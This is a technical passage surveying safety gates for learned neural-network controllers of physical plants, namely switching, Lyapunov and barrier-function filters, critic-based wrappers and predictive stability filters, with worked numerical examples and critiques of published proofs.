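*Neural Simplex Architecture* proposes two rules that make frequent switching less likely. In the first, the gate simulates the plant with the network in control for a fixed number of steps and returns control to the network if it would not have to intervene in those steps. In the second, the gate returns control when the state is at least a distance ε from the switching boundary. The printed formula for the second rule uses the largest distance from the current state to any state at which the gate would intervene, but the rule makes sense only with the smallest distance.

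The team used the distance rule for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, the gate intervenes when the nearest obstacle is about 0.41 metres away and returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs at least five control steps to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so the gate will not have to intervene again during the next four steps, whatever the network commands. This is hysteresis with a guaranteed dwell time, and it uses no information about the network.

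The team used the simulation rule with a horizon of 10 steps for a simulated artificial pancreas, whose fallback controller switches off the insulin pump. This rule returns control to the network sooner if the network is behaving well. But a network with memory or random outputs may behave differently from the simulation, and the gate then has to intervene again earlier than expected. The paper mentions a more cautious rule from earlier work, which returns control only if the plant will be safe for the next two steps under any controller.

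While the fallback controller drives, the design retrains the network on the simulated consequences of the commands the network would have sent. The rover's gate intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the fallback controller drove for about 156 steps in each of them. In 1,000 test runs without the gate, this retraining reduced the number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8, and raised the number in which the rover reached its destination from 865 to 970. The pancreas experiment deliberately started with a poorly trained network, and the gate intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

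These results suggest that retraining makes interventions rarer, but a proof for arbitrary networks cannot rely on it. The team argues that the return rule does not affect safety, which is correct because the gate still tests every command. But the rule does not ensure convergence. In the running example, take d = 0, a trip level of 0.8 and a simulation horizon of 0.3 seconds. When x falls to 0.333, the gate returns control to a network that sends +1, so x rises to 0.8 again and the cycle repeats forever.

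### A ceiling on V that only falls

Waiting longer in the fallback mode would not end this cycle either, so the gate must also limit how much of the fallback controller's progress the network can undo. It can store a ceiling on V, take control from the network when V reaches the ceiling, and lower the ceiling over time. If the ceiling falls to zero, V must also fall to zero.

The ceiling must fall while the network is in control, as well as after each intervention. If it fell only after interventions, a network that sends u = −x could hold the running example at 0.5 without ever triggering one.

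A gate with a delay cannot enforce an arbitrarily low ceiling. In the running example with d = 0 and T = 0.05 seconds, a command of +1 moves the state from zero to e^0.05 − 1 = 0.051 before the fallback controller can act. To keep |x| below a ceiling C, the gate has to trip at (1 + C)e^(−0.05) − 1. The table shows how this trip level shrinks as the ceiling halves. The last column shows how long a constant command of +1 can push the state outwards if the gate returns control at half the trip level.

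| Ceiling on \|x\| | Trip level | Time under a constant +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.712 | 0.28 s |
| 0.4 | 0.332 | 0.18 s |
| 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.11 s |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.07 s |
| 0.05 | None | None |

The designer can stop the gate from lowering the ceiling below, say, 0.06, which gives practical stability with a known distance of 0.06, or leave the fallback controller in charge permanently once the ceiling gets that low. With the second option, the state converges to zero, but the operator can no longer use the network. With disturbances of up to 0.1, even the fallback controller guarantees only |x| ≤ 0.1, and from there the worst command can move the state to 0.162 in 0.05 seconds.

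### Opportunistic switching

Wintz, Sanfelice and Hespanha (2022), in *Global Asymptotic Stability of Nonlinear Systems while Exploiting Properties of Uncertified Feedback*, turn the falling ceiling into a complete switching rule and prove that it makes the target asymptotically stable from every starting state. Their fallback controller has a Lyapunov function V, whereas the other controller has no certificate. At every moment the gate calculates W, the rate at which V would change if the uncertified controller were driving:

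W = ∇V(x) · f(x, u_learned).

Two thresholds, σ₀ and σ₁, depend on the distance from the target, and σ₀ is always the larger. The gate returns control when W ≤ −σ₀, that is, when the learned controller would reduce V quickly. At that moment it sets the ceiling v to the current value of V. While the learned controller drives, the ceiling changes at the rate

v' = −σ₁ − k(v − V),

where k is a positive constant. The gate takes control away only when two conditions hold together: V has reached the ceiling, and W ≥ −σ₁, which means that V is no longer falling fast enough.

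Right after the return, V falls faster than the ceiling because σ₀ is larger than σ₁, which opens a gap between them. V may later rise within that gap without triggering an intervention. The term with k closes the gap over time, so a larger k makes the gate stricter and leaves the network less freedom.

The proof uses the larger of the two numbers, max{V, v}, as a Lyapunov function for the whole loop. There are three cases to check:

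- Under the fallback controller, V falls because the controller is certified, and the gate makes v decay as well.
- Under the learned controller with V below the ceiling, v is the larger number, and it falls by design.
- Under the learned controller with V at or above the ceiling, the gate allows the controller to continue only if V is falling at a rate of at least σ₁.

At a switch, the gate sets v equal to V, so the maximum does not rise. The maximum therefore falls everywhere except at the target, and V converges to zero. The conditions for the two switches can't hold at the same state, so some time must pass between them, which rules out Zeno behaviour.

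Wintz and colleagues illustrate the rule with the plant x' = u, a fallback controller u = −x and an uncertified controller u = −x³. The cubic controller is faster far from the target but very slow close to it. From x = 2, the gate uses the cubic controller first. After 0.4 seconds, V no longer falls fast enough, but it is still below the ceiling, so the gate keeps the cubic controller. After about 0.9 seconds, the ceiling has fallen to V, and the fallback controller takes over. The combination converges faster than either controller alone.

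In a second example, the uncertified controller minimises a cost for a linearised version of the plant. It uses much less control effort near the target, but nobody knows how far from the target it still works. With k = 1, the gate keeps using it near the target, even though V briefly falls too slowly. With k = 4, the ceiling drops sooner, so the gate switches to the fallback controller, which makes control effort spike before the gate switches back.

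The rule also prevents the endless cycle in the running example. Suppose d = 0, the state starts at x = −0.5, and the network always sends +1. At first this command moves the state towards zero, so the gate can give the network control. The state passes zero and keeps rising until V reaches the ceiling, which happens before x = 0.5 because the ceiling started at V(−0.5) and has only fallen since. The fallback controller then brings x back towards zero from above. While x is positive, a command of +1 would always increase V, so the gate never returns control to the network and the state converges.

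The theorem assumes that the learned controller is a continuous function of the state and that the gate has an exact model, monitors the plant continuously and switches instantly. The plant has no constraints, and its fallback controller works from every starting state. The same argument applies locally to a plant with a limited recoverable region if V and the ceiling both start low enough. Wintz and colleagues show that the result still holds under sufficiently small disturbances, but they do not calculate how small. If the gate is delayed by T seconds, V can exceed the ceiling by as much as it can grow in that time, so the distances of 0.051 and 0.162 given above still apply.

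A network with memory or random outputs violates the continuity assumption and can cause chattering again. It can propose a good command until the gate returns control, immediately send a bad one, lose control, and then propose a good one again. Each switch follows the rule, but the rule does not require any time between them. A minimum time in the fallback mode prevents this without weakening the convergence argument, because both V and the ceiling fall during that time.

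## Correcting each command with a Lyapunov inequality

At every moment, a filtering gate computes which commands would reduce a Lyapunov function fast enough and sends the actuators the one closest to the learned controller's command. A switching gate discards the learned controller's whole command, even when a small change would make it harmless.

### Control Lyapunov functions

Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, which describes a plant together with a particular controller, a control Lyapunov function describes the plant alone. It is zero at the target and positive at every other state, where at least one permitted command makes it decrease. Zvi Artstein and Eduardo Sontag developed the idea in the 1980s.

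The method works best for plants that are affine in the command, which means that their equations have the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u.

Many mechanical plants have this form because forces and torques enter their equations of motion linearly. The rate of change of V is then ∇V·f(x) + ∇V·g(x)u. The designer picks a function W(x), positive everywhere except at the target, and demands V' ≤ −W(x). With a(x) = ∇V·f(x) + W(x) and b(x) = ∇V·g(x), the demand becomes

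a(x) + b(x)·u ≤ 0.

If there is a disturbance, a(x) also includes the largest increase in V that the disturbance can cause. At a given state, a and b are constants, so the admissible commands lie on one side of a line or plane.

A certified fallback controller already provides a control Lyapunov function V. If V falls at rate W under the fallback controller, the fallback command always satisfies the inequality, so at least one admissible command exists.

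### The smallest correction

The filter solves a small optimisation problem in every control period:

minimise |u − u_L|² subject to a(x) + b(x)·u ≤ 0 and u in U,

where u_L is the learned controller's proposal and U is the set of commands the actuators accept. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly and reliably when U is a box. Without actuator limits the solution is a formula:

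u = u_L − b·max(0, a + b·u_L)/|b|².

The correction leaves a proposed command unchanged if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise replaces it with the nearest admissible command. If the plant is not affine in the command, finding that replacement may no longer be a convex problem, and Jäger and colleagues note that a worst-case computing time is then difficult to guarantee.

### Why the proof covers every proposed command

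Suppose the program has a solution at every state in a sublevel set V ≤ c, and the filtered equations of motion have a solution x(t) for every sequence of proposed commands. Then V' ≤ −W along every trajectory that starts in the set. By Lyapunov's direct method, the state stays in the set, remains close to the target if it starts close, and converges to the target.

This argument does not use the proposed command, so the same bounds hold for every network. They also hold from every starting time. The filter therefore achieves asymptotic stability from every time onward, which is the strongest of the five claims.

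Both assumptions need checking. If the program has no solution at some state in the set, the gate has to send a command that the proof does not cover. The second assumption can fail even when the program always has exactly one solution, because that solution may jump as the state changes. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026) gives an example in which all the equations are smooth, yet the optimal value is 1 at every state near the target and 2 at the target itself. A differential equation with such a jump may have no solution, in which case there is no trajectory to which the proof can apply.

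### The filter in the running example

Take x' = x + u + d with V = x²/2 and demand that V fall at a rate of at least 0.5x². For positive x the worst disturbance is +0.1, so the command must satisfy

x(x + u + 0.1) ≤ −0.5x², which means u ≤ −1.5x − 0.1.

For negative x, the mirror-image condition is u ≥ −1.5x + 0.1. At x = 0.4, the upper limit on u is −0.7. A proposed command of −0.3 would let the state grow at a rate of up to 0.2, so the filter changes it to −0.7, which makes the state shrink at a rate of at least 0.2. A proposed command of −0.9 passes unchanged. Since 0.5x² equals V, the distance from the target falls at least as fast as e^(−t/2), whatever the network proposes.

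This guarantee shrinks the region where the gate can operate. Beyond x = 0.6 the limit is below −1, which the actuator cannot deliver, so the feasible region is |x| ≤ 0.6 even though the fallback controller can recover the plant from any state with |x| < 0.9. In general, a required decrease of c·x² is feasible for |x| ≤ 0.9/(1 + c). The designer can recover the lost region by requiring only |x|(0.9 − |x|) beyond 0.6, which is the fastest decrease the actuator can guarantee there. The filter then always sends the full corrective command in that outer region, so the network has no influence there.

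The network also has little freedom inside the feasible region. At x = 0.4 it can choose only commands from −1 to −0.7, which affect how fast the plant returns but not whether it does. Some tasks require V to rise temporarily, such as swinging a pendulum back and forth to get it upright. A filter that requires V to decrease at every moment rules this out, whereas a gate that checks a planned path only needs V to decrease over the whole plan.

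### The jump at zero and its repair

The limit on the command changes abruptly at the target, from at least +0.1 just below zero to at most −0.1 just above it. If the network always sends +1, the filter passes it below zero and replaces it with about −0.1 above zero. With d = 0, the state falls from 0.4 to zero in 2 ln 3 = 2.2 seconds. At x = 0 the inequality permits every command, so the filter passes +1, which would make the state rise. But at any positive x the filter's command makes the state fall, so no function x(t) satisfies the equation from then on.

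On a real machine the command chatters between the two values. A gate that updates every 0.05 seconds also holds each command for too long near the target. If x is just above zero, the network may send −1, and the gate accepts it because it reduces V at that moment. With the worst disturbance, the state overshoots to −1.1 × (e^0.05 − 1) = −0.056 before the next update.

The usual repair is a dead zone, a small region around the target in which the filter does not enforce the inequality. Simply switching the inequality off at |x| = 0.2 would move the jump, and the chattering, to that point. The limit on the command has to change gradually. For example, the filter can allow any command up to x = 0.1 and then lower the upper limit in a straight line from 1 to −0.4 at x = 0.2, where it meets the original limit:

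u ≤ 1 − 14(x − 0.1) for x between 0.1 and 0.2.

When the same rule is mirrored for negative x, the filtered command no longer jumps as the state changes, so a solution exists for every sequence of proposals. V falls at the required rate whenever |x| is between 0.2 and 0.6, so every trajectory from the feasible region approaches the interval |x| ≤ 0.2 and cannot leave it after entering. The system is therefore practically stable, with a known distance of 0.2 from the origin.

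The drawback is that the plant is no longer guaranteed to reach its target. If d = 0, a constant proposal of +1 now holds it at x = 2.4/13 ≈ 0.185. This is still much closer to the target than under the switching gate, where the same network drove the state up to 0.8 in every cycle.

A narrower dead zone would keep the plant closer to the target, but its limit has to fall more steeply. For a dead zone of half-width r built in the same way, the slope is 2.2/r + 3. If the gate updates every 0.05 seconds, a slope above 40 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last, and the command starts to oscillate again. The half-width therefore cannot be less than about 0.06.

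### Barrier functions

If the operator only needs the plant to stay within limits, a weaker inequality is enough. Let h(x) be a function that is non-negative at the permitted states and negative at the forbidden ones. It is a control barrier function if at every permitted state some command satisfies

h' ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. As in Bb-Simplex, this inequality keeps the plant out of the forbidden states, but here the filter imposes it directly on each command.

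In the running example, take h = 0.81 − x² and α(h) = h. For positive x, the command must then satisfy

u ≤ (0.81 − x²)/(2x) − x − 0.1.

At x = 0.4 the limit is +0.31, whereas the Lyapunov filter's is −0.7, so the proposed −0.3 passes unchanged. The program is also feasible up to |x| = 0.9. But with this filter, a constant proposal of +1 can hold the plant at x = 0.81 forever if d = 0, and even closer to 0.9 under the worst disturbance.

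Jäger and colleagues list two practical problems with barrier filters. Small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the command chatter. Limits on the actuators or conflicts between several constraints can also leave the program without a solution.

### When the two constraints conflict

A designer may want to include both inequalities, the barrier constraint to avoid an obstacle and the Lyapunov constraint to reach the target. At some states no command satisfies both. The common solution is to make the Lyapunov constraint soft by adding a slack variable w:

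minimise |u − u_L|² + p·w² subject to V' ≤ −W(x) + w and h' ≥ −α(h).

The program now lets V decrease more slowly, or even increase, with a penalty set by the weight p. Reis and Aguiar (2024) prove in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* that such a program is always feasible at permitted states if there is only one barrier function, or if the plant stands still whenever the command is zero. Their result assumes the actuators have no limits.

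The slack invalidates the stability proof even without an obstacle. If the proposal violates the original inequality by s, the filtered command still violates it by s/(1 + p|b|²). Near the target b approaches zero, so the filter barely corrects the command. The soft constraint therefore acts like a dead zone whose width depends on p. In the running example with d = 0 and no barrier, a constant proposal of +1 holds the plant at 0.24 for p = 100 and at 0.03 for p = 10,000.

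Obstacles cause worse problems. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied a simple plant, a point in the plane that moves with the commanded velocity. The target is the origin, the Lyapunov function is V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂², and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The quadratic program looks for the smallest command that satisfies the constraints, which is equivalent to correcting a network that always sends zero.

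At the top of the disc, (0, 4.5), the point would have to move down to reduce V, but the barrier constraint forbids downward motion. Sideways motion changes neither V nor h to first order. The program therefore has no solution there if the Lyapunov constraint is hard, and if it is soft, the best command is zero for every value of p, so the point stays there permanently.

This resting point also attracts nearby trajectories. Along the edge of the disc, V has a local minimum at the top because it rises so steeply sideways. From anywhere on the edge within 66° of the top, the filter moves the state back toward the top. In simulations by Reis and colleagues, even a trajectory starting at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the target. Their theorem on when such points are stable requires a curvature condition to hold in every direction. This example does not meet that condition,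 but the curvature along the edge determines whether the point is stable.

If V is (x₁² + x₂²)/2 instead, the top of the disc is still a resting point, but it is unstable, and only trajectories that come straight down the line behind the obstacle end there. With a bounded obstacle in the plane, no continuous feedback that depends only on the state can bring the system to the target from every starting state.

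Most remedies therefore reshape V. Reis and colleagues rotate V while the plant moves. Their program chooses the rotation along with the command, and an extra barrier constraint prevents the slopes of V and h from lining up near the obstacle. They prove that no resting points remain on the boundary under certain conditions on g and h, but this alone does not show that every trajectory reaches the target. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates every resting point for general plants that are affine in the command and proposes a modified program.

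Reis and Aguiar call V and h compatible if the program creates no stable resting point other than the target. They derive conditions for compatibility when V and h are quadratic and the plant either is linear or can move in every direction but stays still without a command. Their controller gradually changes the shape of V to meet these conditions. They also warn that another remedy, perturbing the constraints to free a stuck plant, can push a plant stuck at the boundary into the forbidden region.

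None of these results covers an arbitrary learned controller, because they analyse a program without proposals. That case corresponds to a network that always proposes zero, but a gate has to keep the plant stable under every sequence of proposals, and another sequence could hold the plant at a different state. A designer who needs a proof for every proposal can choose a V with a sublevel set entirely inside the permitted states and enforce a hard Lyapunov inequality on that set. The barrier constraint is then unnecessary, but the certified region may be much smaller.

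### Blending the two commands

A blending gate sends u = w·u_L + (1 − w)·u_F, where u_F is the fallback command and w is now the weight of the learned controller. If the plant is affine in the command, the change in V is the same weighted average:

V' = w·V'_L + (1 − w)·V'_F.

Suppose that the fallback command alone would reduce V at a rate of at least A, and the proposal alone would increase it at a rate of at most B. To make V fall at a rate of at least ρ, the gate needs wB − (1 − w)A ≤ −ρ, so the fallback controller's weight must satisfy

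1 − w ≥ (B + ρ)/(A + B).

In the running example at x = 0.4, the fallback command is −0.8. Under the worst disturbance, A is 0.12 and the demand ρ is 0.08. For a proposed command of −0.3, B is 0.08, so the fallback needs a weight of 0.8 and the blended command is −0.7. For a proposed command of +1, B is 0.6, so the fallback needs a weight of 0.944 and the blended command is again −0.7. With a single actuator, blending with the smallest sufficient weight gives the same result as the quadratic program.

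With several actuators, the blended command lies on the straight line between the two commands and is usually further from the proposal than the program's answer is. But the gate needs no optimisation, and the blended command stays within the actuator limits if both commands do and U is convex. Like the filter, the gate cannot guarantee more than the fallback controller can deliver. In the running example, A is less than ρ below x = 0.2, so no weight is large enough, and the guarantee is again practical stability with a distance of 0.2.

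The gate has to calculate the fallback's weight from the network's actual proposal. Many designs use a weight that depends only on the state, which Jäger and colleagues note makes them hard to certify because the two commands can cancel each other and create unintended resting points. In the running example, suppose the fallback's weight grows in proportion to |x| and reaches 1 at |x| = 0.8. If the network always sends +1 and d = 0, the two commands balance at x = 0.67, and the plant stays there. A weight that depends only on the state is safe if it is set for the worst possible proposal, but at x = 0.4 the fallback then gets 94% of the control whatever the network proposes.

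The averaging formula fails for plants that are not affine in the command. For example, if x' = 0.5 − u² and x is positive, the commands u = +1 and u = −1 both reduce x at a rate of 0.5, but their average, u = 0, increases x at the same rate.

### Gates that use a critic

All the gates above need a model of the plant to calculate V'. Reinforcement learning offers a possible substitute. Many of its algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the total reward (or cost) the controller will collect from the current state onward. Under the optimal controller, and with suitable costs, the true remaining cost falls at every step and is a Lyapunov function. *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that this decrease is uncertain under a learned controller because it depends on how far that controller is from the optimal one, a difference nobody can bound in advance.

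*Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) combines a critic with a fallback controller. At each step, the algorithm tries to update the critic so that its estimate of the remaining cost is lower than the last accepted estimate by at least a fixed margin. If the update succeeds, the learned action can go ahead. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts. Because the estimate cannot fall below zero, the update can succeed only finitely many times. The fallback controller then takes over permanently and brings the plant to its target.

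*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a gate for networks that have already been trained. The critic now estimates reward, so higher is better. The gate accepts a learned action if the critic's value for the current state exceeds a stored reference value by at least ν, and the new value then becomes the reference. It also accepts other learned actions at random, with a probability that shrinks fast enough to keep the total number of these acceptances finite. If the critic's values have a maximum, the reference can increase at most (maximum − first value)/ν times.

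*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) extended the theory and tested the gate on four simulated tasks. The table gives the results for a well-trained network swinging up a pendulum, averaged over 100 runs. The modes differ in how readily the gate accepts actions at random; in the conservative mode it never does.

| Controller | Average return (higher is better) | Runs that ended at the goal | Actions from the fallback |
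|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 | 100% | 100% |
| Gate, conservative | −215 | 100% | 88% |
| Gate, balanced | −220 | 100% | 74% |
| Gate, almost open | −306 | 84% | 60% |
| Network alone | −341 | 77% | 0% |

The conservative gate did better than either controller alone, although the network supplied only about one action in eight. The more permissive modes can perform badly. In a task where a robot could collect a treasure on the way to its goal, one mode earned nearly the highest return but ended at the goal in only 6% of runs. The theorem guarantees that the plant will eventually approach the goal, but not within any particular time, so this result does not contradict it. On the pendulum, ν was about 0.0155 and the critic's maximum was 0. If the critic starts at −300, the proof allows more than 19,000 accepted improvements, whereas a test run lasted 200 steps.

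In this proof, the critic limits how often the network can act, and the convergence comes entirely from the fallback controller. Despite its name, the critic does not act as a Lyapunov function. The theorem requires only that its values have an upper limit, which Malaniya and colleagues enforce by clipping, so even a critic with random weights would meet the requirement. A good critic improves performance because it lets the network act at useful moments.

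The crucial assumption is therefore that the fallback controller reaches the goal from every state. Formally, Malaniya and colleagues require it to succeed with probability at least 1 − ε. For a fallback policy that depends only on the current state, this implies success with probability 1, since a run that has not yet succeeded always has at least a 1 − ε chance of doing so. No fallback controller can meet this requirement for an unstable plant with limited actuators. In the running example with d = 0 and a control period of 0.05 seconds, 14 consecutive accepted commands of +1 move the state from zero past 1, where no controller can recover it. Such a plant also needs a gate that keeps the state within the recoverable region. Malaniya and colleagues state that their method does not prevent constraint violations.

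Under stronger assumptions, they also prove bounds on the distance from the goal. But their bound on the probability of ever exceeding a given distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it is of little use for long runs.

*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya et al., 2026) presents a related method that uses the same acceptance rule during training, gradually gives the network all control, and then removes the gate. In the paper's tests, the finished network reached the goal more often than networks trained by competing methods. However, its guarantee is only a lower bound on the probability of success and relies on assumptions about the network itself, so it does not extend to arbitrary commands.

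Osinenko's 2026 method is closer to a true Lyapunov proof, but it requires a known plant. The critic V(x, θ) has adjustable parameters θ that change while the plant is running, so V' includes a term for their motion. An optimisation chooses this motion so that θ stays within its bounds and V falls at the required rate. If this is always possible and solutions exist, the state converges to the target.

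A command that satisfies the inequality may not always exist, even for the plant x' = x + u. Osinenko takes V = θx², with θ between 0.1 and 1, and the command u = −2θx. At θ = 0.75 this command stabilises the plant. At θ = 0.1 it is too weak, so x grows, and V could fall only if θ also fell, which its lower bound prevents. A falling V also guarantees less about the state when θ can change. If θ drops from 1 to 0.1, |x| can grow by a factor of up to √10 (about 3.2) without V rising.

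In simulation, the method brought a pole on a cart upright from all 600 sampled starting states. The simulation had no friction, sensor noise or limit on the cart's travel. Osinenko's controller used less computing time than a standard controller that plans ahead, but it took longer to settle and moved the cart further. The critic determines the command in this design, so the method does not protect a plant from an arbitrary network.

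## Checking a predicted recovery path

The Lyapunov inequality limits how each command may change V at that moment, so the designer needs a V that works throughout the operating region. A predictive safety filter needs a certificate only for a small set of states near the target. In every control period, the filter checks whether the plant could still return to that set after the proposed command.

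### Planning again at every step

The filter works in steps of one control period, so the equations of motion now give the next state, x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k). At each step it measures the state and searches for a plan, which is a sequence of N commands u₀, …, u_(N−1). Among all plans that meet the following conditions, it chooses one whose first command is closest to the network's proposal:

- every predicted state is permitted,
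- every command is within the actuator limits,
- the last predicted state lies in the terminal set.

The filter sends only the first command of each plan and plans again at the next step. A proposal therefore passes unchanged if at least one valid plan starts with it. The method comes from model predictive control, which also plans again at every step but picks the plan that minimizes an objective function.

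The terminal set must contain only permitted states and be invariant under a simple terminal controller. If the model is exact and the filter has a valid plan at one step, it also has one at the next. It can drop the command it has just sent, keep the other N − 1 and add the terminal controller's command at the end. This shifted plan follows the old path into the terminal set and stays there. The filter is therefore recursively feasible, and the plant satisfies its constraints at every step, whatever the network proposes. The filter checks the constraints only at the time steps, so a fast plant needs an extra margin to avoid violating them in between.

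Planning also enlarges the region in which the gate can operate. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) states the general principle that the plant can be kept in a larger set, made up of all states from which a backup controller reaches an invariant set without breaking a constraint. The running example with d = 0 can use the terminal set |x| ≤ 0.5, where the fallback command −2x does not saturate. With a control period of 0.05 seconds and N = 20, the filter then has a plan from every state with |x| ≤ 0.816, and increasing N to 40 raises that limit to 0.932.

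### A recovery that never happens

Suppose the network in the running example always sends +1 and the permitted states are |x| ≤ 0.95. The filter lets the state rise as long as 19 further commands of −1 would bring it back to 0.5, which holds up to x = 0.807. It then sends −0.807 at every step, and the plant stays at 0.807 forever. Every plan would return the plant to the terminal set within a second, but the filter carries out only the first command and then makes a new plan that postpones the return again. With a longer horizon, the plant settles even farther from the terminal set, at 0.929 for N = 40.

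### A plan whose cost must fall

Milios and colleagues, at Bosch and the University of Stuttgart, prevent this by giving each plan a cost and limiting it. The stability cost of a plan is

J = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + V_f(x_N).

The stage cost ℓ is zero when the state and command are both zero, and it is at least α(|x|), where α(0) = 0 and α increases without limit. The terminal cost V_f accounts for what happens after the plan ends. The filter solves the same problem as before with the added constraint J ≤ J_B(k), where J_B(k) is the stability bound at step k.

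The filter must lower this bound over time, but not so fast that no plan can meet it. Let J*(k) be the cost of the plan chosen at step k and ℓ(k) the stage cost of its first step. The next bound has to satisfy

J*(k) − ρ·ℓ(k) ≤ J_B(k+1) ≤ J*(k) − ζ·ℓ(k),

with 0 < ζ_min ≤ ζ ≤ ρ ≤ 1. The designer must also show that at step k+1 there is always a plan that costs no more than the left-hand side. The upper limit forces the cost down, and the lower limit ensures that a plan remains.

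The shifted plan provides the required guarantee with ρ = 1 if V_f falls by at least the stage cost at every step under the terminal controller. Shifting removes ℓ(k) from the total cost and adds one stage cost at the end, which the fall in V_f at least offsets. The shifted plan therefore has a total cost of at most J*(k) − ℓ(k).

Suppose the current plan costs 10, its first stage cost is 2, ρ = 1 and ζ_min = 0.1. The shifted plan then costs at most 8, and the next bound can be anything from 8 to 9.8. If the filter sets the bound to 9.8, the network can steer the plant onto a path that costs up to 1.8 more than the shifted plan. If the filter sets it to 8, the plant has to make faster progress, so the network has less freedom.

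The algorithm starts with a bound J_B(0), for example γ times the lowest possible cost from the starting state, with γ ≥ 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Measure the state and receive the network's proposal.
2. Find the plan whose first command is closest to the proposal, subject to all the constraints and J ≤ J_B(k).
3. Send the first command of that plan.
4. Choose J_B(k+1) within the two limits.

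### Why every sequence of proposals leads to the target

The first of the proof's three parts establishes recursive feasibility, meaning that a feasible plan exists at every step. One exists at the start because J_B(0) is at least the lowest possible cost. If one exists at step k, the shifted plan satisfies the constraints at step k+1 and costs no more than J_B(k+1), so it is feasible at that step.

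Next, the cost falls. The new plan costs at most J_B(k+1), which gives

J*(k+1) ≤ J*(k) − ζ_min·ℓ(k).

Finally, adding up these inequalities shows that the stage costs along the actual path sum to at most J*(0)/ζ_min, because no plan has a negative cost. For example, if the first plan has cost 10 and ζ_min = 0.1, the total is at most 100. An infinite sum of non-negative numbers can be finite only if the numbers tend to zero, so ℓ(k) → 0 and the state approaches the target.

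The plant also stays close to the target if it starts close, because α(|x_k|) ≤ J*(k) ≤ J_B(0) and the designer chooses J_B(0) to shrink to zero with the starting distance. Together, these results establish the property listed as bounded convergence in the ranking of claims. The proof covers every sequence of proposals because the proposal appears only in the quantity that the filter minimises, not in the constraints.

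Jumps in the filter's command do not affect this proof, because in discrete time every command leads to a next state.

The constraint requires the cost of the whole plan to decrease, so the plant can temporarily move away from the target. With N = 1, the constraint is an ordinary discrete-time control Lyapunov inequality.

### Preventing late excursions

The limit of 100 applies to the total stage cost over all steps. If the stage cost is at least |x|², the plant can spend at most 400 steps at a distance of 0.5 or more from the target, but those steps may come at any time. When the plant rests at the target with a zero command, the stage cost is zero and the bound need not fall. The stored plan may still have a total cost of 5 because it contains a later detour, so the plant could rest at the target for an hour and then leave on the network's command.

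Uniform asymptotic stability, which means asymptotic stability from every time onward, rules this out. To prove it, Milios and colleagues require J_B(k) at every step to be below a bound that depends on the current distance |x_k| and is zero at the target. The bound is therefore almost zero when the plant is near its target.

The filter sets the bound equal to the cost of a stored plan, normally the shifted plan. If the plant is inside the terminal set and the shifted plan's cost exceeds V_f(x), the filter instead stores the terminal controller's plan, whose cost is at most V_f(x). The terminal set must contain a neighbourhood of the target, not just the target. At the target, V_f is zero, so the only plan the filter can accept is to stay there.

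The stronger claim removes the slack the network had before. In the numerical example, the next bound can be at most 8, instead of up to 9.8. If the stored plan has a lower cost than expected, the bound falls below the lower limit in the two-sided condition, although the paper describes the condition as satisfied. The proof still holds because the stored plan's cost equals the bound, so the plan remains valid.

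### A simulated driver changing lanes

Milios and colleagues tested the filter in a simulation of a human driver who changes lanes twice at about 36 kilometres per hour. The model had six state variables, the control period was 20 milliseconds and each plan covered 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. The target was a moving reference path, and the car started half a metre to one side of it. At every step, the filter chose both the command and ζ, which had to be at least 0.1.

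For the first five seconds, the filter passed the driver's commands, including very harsh steering at 4.6 seconds, and ζ averaged 0.18. After that, the commands would have made the car unstable. The filter corrected them and kept the car on course, with ζ at its minimum of 0.1.

The test shows the intended behaviour, with free driving while budget remains and correction afterwards. But it covers only one scenario, with one driver model and a linearised car. The theorem for moving references also covers only bounded convergence, so it does not rule out late departures from the path. Milios and colleagues point to existing methods for adding robustness to disturbances but did not use them in this test.

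### When disturbances push the plant off its plan

A disturbance invalidates the shifted plan because the plant does not arrive where the plan predicted. In *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances*, Didier, Zanelli and colleagues (2024) add feedback to the stored commands in proportion to the difference between the predicted and measured states. They also tighten the plan's constraints by a margin that grows along the horizon, so that the corrected plan is still valid after any permitted disturbance.

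In the running example with a control period of 0.05 seconds, a disturbance of 0.1 can shift the state by 0.005 in one step. Without correction, the error could grow to 0.17 in 20 steps. With a correction of −2 times the error, the error is at most 0.065 after 20 steps and never exceeds 0.1. The correction uses part of the actuator's range, so the last planned command must stay within about ±0.87 instead of ±1. *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems* (2025) uses margins that do not depend on the horizon length and proves convergence to part of a target region.

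Didier and colleagues treat the stored plan as part of the state, which is necessary because the measured state alone does not determine what the filter will accept next. Two plants with the same measured state can have stored plans with different costs, and therefore different bounds. The Lyapunov function is the cost of the pair (state, stored plan), and the result is a version of input-to-state stability for that pair.

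The proof covers every valid plan the solver might return, not only the best one. The plant therefore still converges if the solver stops early, as long as the returned plan meets all the constraints. If the solver finds no valid plan in time, the filter can use the stored plan, which is always valid. Stopping early only makes the command differ more from the network's proposal than necessary. Allowing suboptimal plans matters because the optimisation problem for a nonlinear plant can have many local optima, and a solver may not find the best one in a reasonable time.

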